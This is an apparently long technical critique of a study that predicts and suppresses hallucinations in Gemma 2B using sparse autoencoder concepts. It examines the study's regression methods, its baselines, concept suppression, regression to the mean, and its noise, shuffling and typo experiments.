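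The second component also reverses the apparent effect of concept B. With one component, B lowers the predicted score, but in the exact formula B raises it. B tends to be low where A is high, and A has the stronger link with the score, so B appears to lower the score until the regression takes A into account. A concept's weight in a PLS model is therefore no guide to what the concept does on its own. This is a greater concern with 16,384 overlapping concepts, and it matters when Suresh and colleagues choose ten of them to suppress.

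The formula in their paper covers all four components at once:

ĥ = X_max W (PᵀW)⁻¹ Qᵀ

X_max is the table of max-pooled activations, the columns of W are the weights, and Q contains the slopes. P contains the loadings, which describe how much of each concept PLS subtracts after each component. PLS computes later components from the table left after these subtractions, so the middle term converts their weights to apply to the original activations. With a single component, as in the example, this term equals 1.

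The four-component model can overfit the 905 passages more easily than a model with four adjustable numbers, because PLS uses the scores to choose all 16,384 weights in each component. *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression* (Krämer and Sugiyama, 2010) derives a measure of the method's flexibility and finds that its degrees of freedom typically exceed the number of components. *A non-asymptotic upper bound in prediction for the PLS estimator* (Castelli, Gannaz and Marteau, 2024) identifies conditions under which the estimator's variability may "explode", and shows that adding a ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients, can prevent this. The fit on the training passages is therefore poor evidence of how well the model predicts, and only the cross-validated results count.

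The number of components also matters, because it controls how tightly PLS restricts the regression. The gene-expression study used a second cross-validation inside the training data to choose the number, without using the test data. Suresh and colleagues give no reason for using four components. If they tried several numbers and kept the best, their results are too good, though probably only slightly.

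### The results for summaries

The best predictions came from layer 11, with an R² of 0.271 ± 0.010 on passages outside the training data. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52 between predicted and actual scores. The mean squared error was about 27% lower than guessing the average score every time would give. The root-mean-square error, which reflects the typical size of an error, was about 15% lower, since √(1 − 0.271) ≈ 0.85.

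The ±0.010 understates the uncertainty in this R². Suresh and colleagues describe it as one standard deviation, but each test fold has only about 100 passages, so an R² of this size should vary by about 0.08 from fold to fold. The ±0.010 may come from repeating the whole cross-validation with different divisions of the passages. If so, it doesn't include the variation from drawing a new set of articles. With 1,006 new articles of the same kind, the R² could easily change by about 0.02.

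The researchers also tested whether the probe could predict if a summary's hallucination score would be above or below the median. It was right for 73.0% ± 5.3% of passages, compared with 50% for guessing. If its mistakes were evenly split between high-scoring and low-scoring passages, it correctly flagged about 367 of the 503 passages with high scores, missed the other 136, and wrongly flagged about 136 with low scores.

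The median doesn't necessarily separate faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. If the hallucination rate was close to Gemma 1.1 2B's 27.8%, nearly half of the summaries with above-median hallucination scores passed HHEM's threshold of 0.5, so the probe's accuracy partly reflects ranking some acceptable summaries as worse than others. The worst quarter of the summaries had a mean hallucination score of 0.91, which makes them more clearly unfaithful. A probe might do better at identifying these than at splitting the collection in half, but Suresh and colleagues don't report its accuracy for that task.

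### The difference between layers

The concepts at layer 18 did not predict the scores better than chance. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are most prone to "conceptual wandering", their term for activating concepts that the input does not justify, and that later layers contribute little.

A simpler explanation for the failure at layer 18 is that it is the model's last layer. No attention block follows it, so the vectors it produces for the passage's tokens can't influence the summary. The only exception is the vector of the prompt's final token, which determines the summary's first word. The other vectors mostly serve to predict the next token of the passage. The researchers did not test layers 14 to 17, whose output can still affect the summary, so the results don't show where the useful information disappears.

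A low score could also mean that this SAE represents its layer less well than the other SAEs represent theirs. On TriviaQA, where the paper's tables label the last layer as layer 17, it reached an AUC of 59.1 ± 1.9, compared with 50 for guessing.

### The results for question answering

Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on three question sets. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA are closed-book, while in CoQA the model reads a passage and a conversation about it, then answers the next question. The probe had to predict which answers the official scoring rules would mark as wrong.

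They compared it with five existing detectors. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is to the model, and the energy score is a related measure based on the model's raw outputs for each possible token. Normalised entropy estimates the model's uncertainty about its answer, corrected for length. Lexical similarity measures how many words several sampled answers have in common, and EigenScore measures how far apart such answers are in the model's activations. The table shows AUCs times 100, with one standard deviation across the ten folds. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, they compared it only with perplexity and the energy score.

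| Test and scoring rule | SAE probe, layer 11 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, written answers, BLEU | 60.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 5.4 (EigenScore) |
| TruthfulQA, written answers, ROUGE-1 | 56.3 ± 4.3 | 51.8 ± 4.8 (EigenScore) |
| TruthfulQA, written answers, ROUGE-2 | 58.3 ± 9.1 | 53.0 ± 5.7 (lexical similarity) |
| TruthfulQA, written answers, ROUGE-L | 57.3 ± 4.0 | 52.4 ± 3.6 (energy score) |
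| TruthfulQA, one correct choice | 61.1 ± 2.6 | 50.0 ± 4.2 (energy score) |
| TruthfulQA, several correct choices | 63.2 ± 3.5 | 49.8 ± 0.3 (energy score) |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 70.8 ± 2.6 | 68.9 ± 2.9 (lexical similarity) |
| CoQA, exact match | 53.9 ± 2.6 | 66.4 ± 1.6 (lexical similarity) |
| CoQA, F1 | 52.1 ± 1.1 | 59.0 ± 2.0 (lexical similarity) |

The paper's claim that the probe "significantly outperforms" the established methods on every set except CoQA is too strong for TriviaQA, where the probe's lead over lexical similarity is 1.9 points, less than the standard deviation of either method. Both methods used the same folds, so a fold-by-fold comparison might show a consistent lead, but the paper gives only the averages. The lead also depends on the layer, as the probes at layers 1 and 7 scored 66.3 and 65.6, below lexical similarity.

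On TruthfulQA, the probe's lead is larger, but its AUCs are low, between 56.3 and 63.2. BLEU and the three ROUGE rules all label the same answers by word overlap with reference answers, which is an imperfect criterion, so agreement across these four rows adds little independent evidence.

Of the three sets, CoQA is the most relevant to faithfulness because the model has a source text to answer from, but the probe was barely better than guessing on it. Max pooling may be part of the reason. The passage in a CoQA prompt is much longer than the question, so it probably determines most of the pooled values, and pooling could easily lose a detail that makes the question hard. Summarization involves no question, so its difficulty can depend only on the passage. Even so, the result means that success on summaries doesn't extend to every task with a source text.

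### Training and untrained rivals

The comparison gives the probe a large advantage, because only the probe learned from labeled examples of right and wrong answers. In each round, it trained on nine tenths of a question set and predicted the rest, so it could learn, for example, which subjects in TriviaQA the model usually gets wrong. Lexical similarity, which uses no labels, nearly matched the probe on TriviaQA and beat it on CoQA. A fairer comparison would be with another model trained on the same labels, such as one that counts the words in each question.

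The competing methods also have an advantage, because they can use the model's output. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) treats detection before and after the answer as separate tasks. Suresh and colleagues are right that it is impressive for a method without access to the answer to match one that has it. But the methods differ in both their access to the output and their use of labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

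Some of the rival methods' results also look odd. On CoQA, perplexity had an AUC of 50.0 ± 0.0 under both scoring rules, and normalised entropy had 49.9 ± 0.1 and 50.0 ± 0.1. On TriviaQA, the energy score had 50.0 ± 0.1. A detector that ranks answers at random should average about 50, but its AUC would normally vary by a point or more between folds, as the AUCs of lexical similarity and EigenScore do. A spread near zero suggests that the detector gave almost every answer the same score, or that the evaluation converted its scores to the same label for nearly all answers. Either way, these results are a poor guide to how well the three methods can work. The comparison also omits the semantic-entropy method of Farquhar and colleagues, which needs no labelled examples either.

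### "Reliably predicted"

Suresh and colleagues write in their abstract that hallucinations "can be reliably predicted" from concept patterns. Mila, the Quebec institute where the researchers work, goes further in its article *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, claiming that monitoring the concepts can predict whether a model is about to hallucinate "even before it generates an output". The article describes the method under the heading "Ready for deployment".

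The word "reliably" is accurate in the sense that the concepts in a passage are related to the score of its summary in this collection, since an R² of 0.271 across 1,006 passages is far too high to be luck. But a warning system needs reliable predictions for individual passages, and the probe does not provide them. It leaves almost three quarters of the variance unexplained and puts about one passage in four on the wrong side of the median. The evidence also comes from only one model, with about two billion parameters. Suresh and colleagues say they don't know how their findings would carry over to the largest models, and they leave longer texts and higher sampling temperatures to future work.

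### What a simpler predictor might achieve

The probe's predictions depend only on the text of the passage. The SAE may extract information about how Gemma 2B processes the passage that would be hard to obtain in any other way. Or it may only capture the passage's length, subject and style, which can indicate that a passage is hard to summarise and which simpler methods could measure. For summaries, Suresh and colleagues report no baseline that could distinguish these possibilities, such as predicting the score from passage length, topic or the raw activations.

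Length is the easiest explanation to test. The passages range from a sentence or two to full news articles, and a model might add invented material when summarizing a very short passage or mix up names in a long one. The probe's inputs indirectly reflect length, because max-pooled activations tend to be higher for longer texts. A correlation of 0.3 between length and the hallucination score would by itself give an R² of 0.09, a third of the reported figure.

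Topic could have a similar effect. Gemma 2B's summary of the article on Arsène Wenger mixed up clubs, players and managers. If it often makes such errors about football, any concept active on football reports will help predict unfaithful summaries, even if it doesn't cause the errors. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes this problem for question answering. If a model answers science questions well and history questions badly, a predictor can do well by recognising history questions, without using any information about the model's knowledge. The paper proposes a metric, AQE, to estimate how much such shortcuts contribute in a given dataset.

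The results from layer 1 suggest that simple properties of the text account for much of the probe's success, at least on questions. The model can combine little information from different words in one layer, so the concepts there should be fairly close to the words themselves. On the version of TruthfulQA with one correct choice, layers 1 and 11 had the same AUC, 61.1. On the written answers scored by BLEU, layer 1 had 59.4 and layer 11 had 60.0. The difference was larger on TriviaQA, 66.3 against 70.8, so the middle layers may add something there. In all these cases, a predictor that uses only the words of the question might come close to the probe.

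The paper includes one simple baseline, for an image model. The researchers predicted whether the model would mislabel a photograph, first from the pattern of active concepts and then from L0, the number of active concepts. The AUCs were 64.5 ± 1.5 for the pattern and 64.8 ± 1.1 for L0, so in this test, knowing which concepts were active gave no advantage over knowing how many. The paper doesn't report the same comparison for Gemma 2B, although L0 is an obvious baseline given the paper's theory that a model hallucinates when it activates too many concepts.

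Other researchers have compared probes on ordinary activations with predictors that use only text. A common choice is TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones. The results are mixed:

- *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested probes that predict a model's success from its activations before it generates anything. The AUROC was above 0.7 in most settings. The paper also predicted two measures of difficulty, one from human performance and one from the model's own success rate, and on both the linear probe beat TF-IDF and length.
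- *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted correctness on logic problems from the first 48 tokens of a response, before it stated an answer. With the difficulty of the problem included in both baselines, hidden states improved on a TF-IDF predictor by only 0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.050. The true improvement could be zero.
- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 784 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, a model of about the same size as Gemma 2B. Its probes kept their lead over TF-IDF under an alternative set of labels.

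All three studies use questions or problems, so they don't settle what would happen with summaries. They do show that a probe on internal activations sometimes, but not always, finds more than the text already reveals.

The last of the three is also a good template for repeating the Gemma 2B experiment. It has four baselines, each with more information than the one before: the first uses only TF-IDF, the second uses numerical features of the text, the third adds the subject area, and the fourth adds how difficult an annotator expected the question to be. All use the same cross-validation folds as the probe. The equivalent for summaries would be to predict HHEM's scores from the words, from length, from the publication and topic, and from L0. This would need no new summaries and very little computing. If these baselines together reached an R² of 0.25, the SAE concepts would add almost nothing,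 whereas an R² of 0.05 would leave most of the probe's success unexplained.

A separate comparison with a dense probe on the raw activations would test whether the prediction depends on converting them into concepts. If the probe did equally well, the conversion would be unnecessary, though the activations might still contain valuable information about the model's coming errors.

### Uses of a forecast before generation

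For someone who only wants a warning, it may not matter whether the probe recognises hard passages or something peculiar to the model. Even a forecast that only identifies hard passages is useful, because a system could send them to a stronger model or prioritise their summaries for human checking. The forecast takes little extra computation because the model has to process the passage anyway, and the concept activations at layer 11 are available before it starts writing. Lexical similarity and EigenScore, by contrast, require several complete answers.

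But the forecast applies to the passage, so it can't judge a particular summary or indicate which sentence to check. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) builds this limit into its definition of the task. Its target is the model's risk on a prompt x, averaged over all the answers a it might give:

p* = Σ p(a | x) × 1[a is incorrect]

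Here p(a | x) is the probability of answer a, and the last term is 1 for an incorrect answer and 0 for a correct one. If a model gives the wrong answer in three samples out of ten, the best forecast is about 0.3, whichever answer comes next. At temperature 0, as in the Gemma 2B experiment, only one answer is possible, so the risk is the result for that answer. Training on the average score of several sampled summaries per passage would make the labels depend less on one choice of words and would average out some of HHEM's random errors.

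The value of a warning also depends on how often the model fails. Suppose a probe flags 73% of the passages that lead to unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 27% of the others. For a model with a hallucination rate of 27.8%, about half of the flagged passages would lead to unfaithful summaries, which makes them worth checking first. At a rate of 1.5%, the figure for GPT-4o on Vectara's old leaderboard, only about 4 in 100 would, so a reviewer would mostly be checking faithful summaries. The newer leaderboard's long and difficult articles produce much higher rates even for strong models, so a forecast might be more useful there, but the Gemma 2B results don't show whether the probe would be as accurate on those articles.

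## Switching off the predictive concepts

A concept can predict unfaithful summaries without causing them. If Gemma 2B mixes up names in football reports only because the reports contain so many names, switching off a concept for football might change nothing. To find out whether a concept causes unfaithful summaries, researchers have to change its activation and see what happens to the summary.

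Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that data from ordinary prompts generally can't replace such an experiment. Ordinary prompts produce only some combinations of activations, and an intervention can produce others. Two models could therefore give the same output on every ordinary prompt but respond in opposite ways to the same intervention.

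In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the concept that a statistical method ranked first for this task barely changed the probability. Removing the concept ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this was a much smaller edit. Guo and colleagues chose the example afterwards as an illustration, but their overall results show the same pattern. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, linear probes correctly predicted whether removing a concept would raise or lower the output in only 17–35% of the cases where it had an effect. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the activations, gave the right direction in 91–97%. Some of the probes' failures may come from reading only the prompt's final token, since such a probe predicts no change for a concept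 that is active only on earlier tokens. The Gemma 2B probe pools over all the passage's tokens, so it would not have this fault.

### Ranking concepts by VIP

Suresh and colleagues did carry out an intervention. They chose ten concepts at layer 11, where their PLS regression predicted best, using a measure called variable importance in projection (VIP):

VIP of concept j = √( d × Σ SS_c × w_jc² / Σ SS_c )

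Both sums run over the four PLS components c. The number of concepts d is 16,384, w_jc is the weight of concept j in component c, and SS_c is the amount of variation in the hallucination score that component c explains. To compute a concept's VIP, one squares its weight in each component and averages the squares, giving more influence to components that explain more of the score. One then multiplies the average by d and takes the square root. The squared weights in each component add up to 1, so the average squared VIP is also 1, and a concept with a VIP above 1 matters more than average.

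In the earlier example with four passages and two concepts, the first component explains about 85% of the variation and the second explains the remaining 15%. Concept A has squared weights of 0.97 in the first component and 0.03 in the second, and concept B has 0.03 and 0.97. A's VIP is √(2 × (0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.03)), or about 1.3, and B's is about 0.6.

Squaring the weights removes their signs, so a concept that predicts faithful summaries can have as high a VIP as one that predicts unfaithful ones. Suresh and colleagues call their ten concepts the "primary drivers of hallucination", but they don't report checking the signs. If some of the ten predicted faithfulness, and concepts cause what they predict, switching them off should make summaries worse.

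The paper also doesn't report what the ten concepts stand for. Labels would only be guesses, but they could show whether the concepts are news topics, formatting features, or something more closely related to how the model handles a source.

### The suppression

Suresh and colleagues then ran Gemma 2B on the same prompts again. At layer 11, they passed the residual stream through the SAE's encoder, set the ten activations to zero, and decoded the result. Finally, they added back the reconstruction error, the part of the original vector that the SAE had failed to capture:

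x′ = Dz′ + (x − Dz)

Here z′ is the list of activations with those of the ten concepts set to zero. Everything else cancels out, so x′ equals the original vector x minus the contributions of the ten concepts.

The vector for "bridge" in the Harwick item was (2.0, 1.9, 2.3). The SAE rebuilt it as (2.0, 1.8, 2.4) from concept 1 with activation 2 and concept 2 with activation 3. Setting concept 2 to zero and decoding gives (2.0, 0, 0), and adding back the SAE's error, (0, 0.1, −0.1), gives (2.0, 0.1, −0.1). The error is tiny here, but a real SAE can miss a sizeable part of the vector. If the error were not added back, the summary might change because the model had lost that part rather than because concept 2 was switched off.

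The remaining layers process the edited vectors, and the model writes its summary. The paper is unclear about how long the suppression lasts. The main text describes an edit to the input prompt, while the appendix describes one "during Gemma 2B-IT's summary generation". If the edit also covered the summary's tokens, it could directly change the summary's wording as well as how the model processes the passage.

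Suresh and colleagues report the effect on the 252 passages whose original summaries had the highest hallucination scores, a quarter of the collection. The mean score fell from 0.91 to 0.72, still well above HHEM's threshold of 0.5. Scores in the paper's three before-and-after examples fell much further, by 0.84 on average. If every improved summary's score had fallen by that much and the others had stayed the same, fewer than a quarter of the 252 would have improved.

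### Two summaries, before and after

One of the three passages is about a review of older people's care in Wales. Gemma 2B's first summary gave the end of 2023 as the completion date and called the review the first of its kind by a commissioner. Neither claim was in the article. With the ten concepts suppressed, the model wrote a single sentence naming the subject of the review and the commissioner, Sarah Rochira, and the hallucination score dropped by 0.95. The new sentence is more faithful, but it gives none of the review's content and so makes few claims that could be wrong.

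The summary of the Jak Trueman story changed in the opposite way. The original was the vague moral about staying positive, which HHEM had scored as unfaithful although its main fault was omission. The new summary makes many more checkable claims, including Trueman's age, the name of his cancer and the number of Likes on his Facebook page, yet its score is 0.74 lower.

No single effect of suppressing the ten concepts easily explains both changes. A more cautious model should not have added so much detail to the Trueman summary, and one that followed the article more closely should have included more of it in the Welsh summary. Both changes could also have come from a small disturbance to the model, unrelated to what the concepts mean. A language model builds each word on the ones before it, so a different opening can lead to a different summary. For example, the new Trueman summary begins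 with the heading "Summary:", which may have steered the model towards a plainer style.

### Regression to the mean

At temperature 0, Gemma 2B would have repeated its original summaries word for word if its activations had not been edited, so the suppression did cause the summaries to change. Mila goes further in its article, calling the suppressed activations "culprit" concepts and crediting their removal with less hallucinated content and better correctness. The summary test can't support the claim about correctness, because HHEM compares a summary only with its source. The claim about culprits requires evidence that removing these ten concepts, rather than just any ten, lowered the scores.

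The choice of passages makes this doubtful. A summary's score depends partly on the passage and partly on accidents, such as the model's choice of opening words or a mistake by HHEM. The worst quarter contains difficult passages, but also ordinary ones for which the accidents went badly. Any disturbance that makes the model write something else gives those passages another chance, and their average score will probably fall. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Its expected size is

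new group mean = overall mean + r × (old group mean − overall mean)

Here r is the correlation between a passage's scores in the two runs. The formula assumes that the disturbance leaves the overall mean and the spread of the scores unchanged. Suresh and colleagues report neither the overall mean nor r, but suppose that they are 0.40 and 0.63:

0.40 + 0.63 × (0.91 − 0.40) = 0.72

This is exactly the mean they found, even though the calculation assumes that suppression does not make the model more faithful. Testing whether the drop differs from zero would not help, because regression to the mean also produces a drop.

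The other passages, which make up three quarters of the collection, could distinguish the two explanations. They must have started at an average of about 0.23, since the overall mean was 0.40.

| Passages | Original mean | After suppression, if it only disturbs the model | After suppression, if it helps only the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst quarter | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Other three quarters | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
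| Whole collection | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Suresh and colleagues report only the first row, where the two explanations give the same result.

The value of 0.63 is an assumption, but it is within the plausible range. If the suppression left most summaries unchanged, r would be close to 1. At 0.9, regression would lower the mean only to 0.86, and most of the reported drop would need another explanation. If the model wrote a new summary of every passage, r would be the share of the variation in scores that depends on the passage. The probe's R² of 0.271 suggests that this share is at least about 0.27, and at that value the mean would fall to 0.54, further than it did. Of the three printed examples, the Welsh and Trueman summaries have almost entirely new wording, while the one about Arsène Wenger keeps only its first sentence word for word. Suresh and colleagues presented all three as corrected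 hallucinations, so these examples may not be typical.

### Testing on separate passages

The 252 passages are a quarter of the whole collection, and the paper does not describe a separate set for choosing the concepts. The ten concepts therefore seem to have been ranked using these same passages and their original scores. If a concept happened to be strong in several passages whose summaries were poor by chance, it would get a higher VIP, and removing it would then affect those passages more than others.

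Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing concepts on 7,063 prompts and testing interventions on 1,755 others. The Gemma 2B experiment could use its existing cross-validation folds in the same way. Researchers would rank the concepts on nine tenths of the passages, suppress the top ten in the remaining tenth, and repeat this for every fold. They would include every passage in the test fold, whatever its original score.

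### Comparing with other concepts

The paper reports no control in which the researchers suppressed other concepts. Ten concepts chosen at random from the 16,384 would be a poor control, because most concepts are inactive in any one passage. Removing an inactive concept changes nothing, so the summary and its score would stay the same. The ten predictive concepts would then look special merely because they were active.

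*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses a better design, comparing each set of chosen concepts with 20 equally large sets whose members are active about as often and as strongly. On one task, removing nine chosen concepts cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the matched sets left an average accuracy of 93.6%. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar control for 26 concepts linked to self-correction in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Removing those concepts lowered the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing three matched random sets instead, with the same prompts and random seeds, gave an average rate of 4.2%, a rise small enough to be chance.

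For Gemma 2B, the matching should use activations in the 252 passages, since the chosen concepts may be unusually strong there. If matched sets also lowered the mean from 0.91 to about 0.72, the ten concepts would have no special role, but if they lowered it only to 0.88, most of the drop would be specific to the ten. Suresh and colleagues have published their code, so this comparison should be fairly easy to add.

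Removing a set of concepts can have a much larger effect than removing random ones and still increase confabulation. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino removed 200 concepts from Qwen3.6-27B to try to improve how the model handles questions it can't answer. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations beyond that of random sets. But when Claude checked the answers about familiar entities, the share of wrong ones had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero. In the Gemma 2B experiment, people would need to check that the new summaries are faithful and still cover the main points. With HHEM's score alone, a model could appear to improve by writing more sentences like the one about Wales.

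### Turning concepts up and fixing the text

If the ten concepts cause unfaithfulness, strengthening them should increase it. *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* describes a two-way test in models that process images and text. Moving the activations along one SAE direction reduced hallucination, and moving them along another increased it. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which concerns a different kind of model, gives a convenient formula for varying the strength of an edit:

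x′ = x + (α − 1) × Σ z_j d_j

The sum covers the chosen concepts, and d_j is the direction of concept j. With α = 0, the formula is the same as the suppression in Gemma 2B. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the concepts, 1 leaves them unchanged, and larger values amplify them. If the concepts cause hallucination, hallucination scores across the whole collection should rise with α, and faster than for matched random concepts. The random comparison is needed here too because amplifying almost any concept enough may damage the model's writing.

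Repeating the test with a second SAE could show whether the result depends on the particular SAE used. In an image model, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) removes a concept, then removes the closest match found by an SAE trained with a different random seed, and compares how the output changes in each case. Researchers could do the same with the ten Gemma 2B concepts, although the second SAE might split one of them into several.

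Researchers could also keep the original summary fixed and measure how suppressing the concepts changes the probability of its words. In the Welsh summary, for example, they would compare the probability of the invented date with and without the ten concepts. Any disturbance to the model would tend to make its original words less likely, so they would also need to test words that the article supports. If suppressing the ten concepts lowered the probability of unsupported words much more than that of supported words, and suppressing matched random concepts did not, this would be good evidence that the ten concepts contribute to confabulation.

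## How noise, shuffling and typos change the number of active concepts

Suresh and colleagues propose a general theory about transformers to explain why they could predict Gemma 2B's unfaithful summaries. They argue that when an input is unclear, the model activates familiar concepts that the input does not support, and that these concepts lead it to add material that the source lacks. Most of the experiments test whether unclear inputs activate more unsupported concepts, but not whether those concepts make outputs less faithful, which the theory also requires.

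### Concepts from pure noise

To test the least clear input possible, the researchers generated 1.3 million images with no content, in which every pixel had a random value. They ran these through CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Their version has 12 layers and represents each image patch with 768 numbers. At each layer, they trained an SAE with 49,152 concepts using only the activations that the noise produced.

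They then looked up what the concepts responded to in 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection in which each photograph has a label such as "golf ball" or "Siamese cat". For a random sample of concepts, they found the 16 photographs that activated each concept most strongly, and ran two tests:

- Purity: CLIP turns the labels of the 16 photographs into vectors. The concept counts as pure if the average cosine similarity between these vectors is above 0.75, where 1 means that they point the same way.
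- Steerability: the researchers take 32 photographs that don't activate the concept and add its direction, times a strength α, to CLIP's activations. The concept counts as steerable if CLIP's first-choice label for all 32 changes to the most common label among the concept's own photographs. They search a range of values for α.

Many concepts were pure, and a smaller number were steerable, mostly in the early and middle layers. Concepts from the first layers responded to textures and positions. Layer 9 had a concept for bookshelves, and layer 12 had concepts for elephants and jack-o'-lanterns.

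The "elephant" concept gets its name from the photographs that activate it most, so its activation on noise doesn't mean that CLIP detects elephants there. CLIP's training gives similar images similar activations, so the top 16 of 50,000 photographs sorted along almost any direction may well resemble each other. Ruling this out would require running the same tests on random directions and computing the average similarity of 16 random labels, but the paper does neither. A direction is less likely to pass the steerability test by chance, because CLIP has to choose the right label 32 times out of 32. That test shows that adding a large amount of the direction changes how CLIP labels a photograph, but not how much of the direction a noise image contains.

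The researchers also trained a second set of noise SAEs from different random starting weights and compared the two sets' concepts using the Jaccard index. This is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts across both sets. For example, if two SAEs have 100 concepts each and share 25, the index is 25/175, or 14%. The measured index was 35% in the first three layers, 14% at layers 5 and 6, and 25% in the deeper layers.

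Suresh and colleagues interpret these numbers as three phases, in which early layers stay close to the pixels, middle layers represent many possible interpretations, and late layers narrow these to a few. But SAEs with different seeds also find different concepts in ordinary data, so the dip could mean only that middle-layer activations are harder for an SAE to decompose consistently. The training settings also differed between layers, with learning rates varying by a factor of 100. Repeating the comparison with two sets of SAEs trained on photographs would show whether the dip is related to noise.

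### Shuffled words and shuffled images

For the next experiment, the researchers used SAEs trained on ordinary text and photographs, and counted how many concepts were active when they scrambled the input. They cut texts into single words or blocks of 2, 6, 10 or 30 words, then shuffled them. A shuffled text has the same words as the original, so any change in the count must come from the order. The table gives the mean L0, the number of concepts active per token, for some of the 12 layers of Pythia-160m.

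| Layer | Ordinary text | 30-word blocks | 6-word blocks | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 43.7 |
| 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 91.5 | 149.0 |
| 11 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 49.6 | 85.7 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 14.9 |

Shuffling has a large effect on the number of active concepts, and at layers 6, 9 and 11 the effect grows steadily as the shuffled blocks get smaller. At layer 9, shuffling single words more than doubles the count. In early layers, the count hardly changes, which makes sense because these layers combine little information from different words.

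Suresh and colleagues locate the increase in active concepts in the middle layers. In Pythia, the largest absolute increase is in layer 9, and the largest relative increase is in layer 11, which has 2.7 times as many active concepts for shuffled words. Both layers are in the last third of the model, which fits poorly with their conclusion from Gemma 2B that later layers contribute little to conceptual wandering.

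A higher count also doesn't mean that the extra concepts are wrong. After "The council of Harwick voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street", only a few continuations are likely, such as "bridge". After "Tuesday Street the of voted Mill close", almost anything could follow. A model that predicts well should then keep many continuations open, and each may have its own concepts, so the extra concepts could represent justified uncertainty. Distinguishing this from conceptual wandering would require examining which concepts become active, but the paper reports only how many.

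The results for images are much weaker. The researchers cut photographs into squares with sides of 28, 56 or 112 pixels and shuffled them. The largest change was at layer 6 of CLIP, where the mean L0 rose about 4%, from 966 to 1,004, with the smallest squares. At most other layers the count barely changed. At layer 2, for example, it was 757.83 for ordinary photographs and 757.79 for the most heavily shuffled ones.

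These counts are also hard to interpret as numbers of concepts. CLIP's activations have 768 dimensions, so 768 independent directions are enough to build any activation exactly. At every layer except layer 2, the SAE used more than 768 directions for an average patch. The usual argument for SAEs is that a few active directions explain an activation, which doesn't apply when 966 are active. The training settings explain the high counts. At layer 6, the researchers set the L1 penalty's weight λ to 0.00000001, so the penalty did almost nothing to keep concepts inactive.

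The cuts themselves may have caused some of the increase. This version of CLIP reads a photograph as a grid of 49 squares, each 32 pixels wide, and the shuffled pieces don't line up with that grid. Cuts run through all 49 squares when the pieces are 28 pixels wide, 33 squares when they are 56 pixels wide, and 13 when they are 112 pixels wide. The L0 at layer 6 rose by 38, 21 and 8 respectively. The extra concepts may be responding to artificial edges inside the squares rather than to the loss of the photograph's overall meaning. Shuffling whole 32-pixel squares would separate these two explanations.

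### Typos in stories and exam questions

Typos are much more common in practice than shuffled text. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh and colleagues trained a small, 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no typos, so the model had practically never encountered one. The researchers then took new stories and added one typo to each of a chosen share of the words, by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, or changing the capitalisation.

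Each token in this model is a single character, and none of the typos changes the length of a word, so the typos don't change the number of tokens. With an ordinary tokenizer, "bridge" may be one token while "brigde" may be three, and more tokens can activate more concepts.

As the share of misspelled words rose from zero to 100%, the number of different concepts active anywhere in a story at layer 6 grew almost linearly, by nearly 30%. This number is a total for the whole story, while the L0 in the shuffling experiment is an average per token. The total can rise even if no token activates more concepts, as long as different tokens activate different ones. Misspelled words are more varied than correctly spelled ones, so some increase would be expected anyway.

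The researchers next added typos to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and to MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions that may have appeared in models' training data. They left numerals unchanged because a wrong digit could make a mathematics question unanswerable.

| Model and test | No typos | 5% of words | 75% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 66.7% | 51.0% | not given |
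| GPT-4o mini, MMLU | 82.1% | 74.9% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano, MMLU | 91.3% | 86.5% | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-CF | 53.7% | not given | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, MMLU-CF | 65.3% | not given | 59.5% |

Typos make these models answer worse, but Llama's loss on MMLU is strangely large. It lost almost 16 percentage points at the 5% typo rate, which is about three typos in a 60-word question. On MMLU-CF, it lost only 7 points when three quarters of the words had typos. Llama may have memorised some MMLU questions, and typos may have disrupted its recall. If so, part of the MMLU loss is due to failed recall and is weak evidence of how the model handles unclear text.

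Adding more typos increased the number of active concepts at layer 19 of Llama by up to 10.2% on MMLU-CF. But Llama has an ordinary tokenizer, so a misspelled question usually has more tokens than the original, and some of the increase may come from those extra tokens. The experiment therefore lacks the control that makes the small GPT-2 result convincing. The researchers could measure only accuracy for the two OpenAI models because they had no access to those models' internal activations.

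### The energy score

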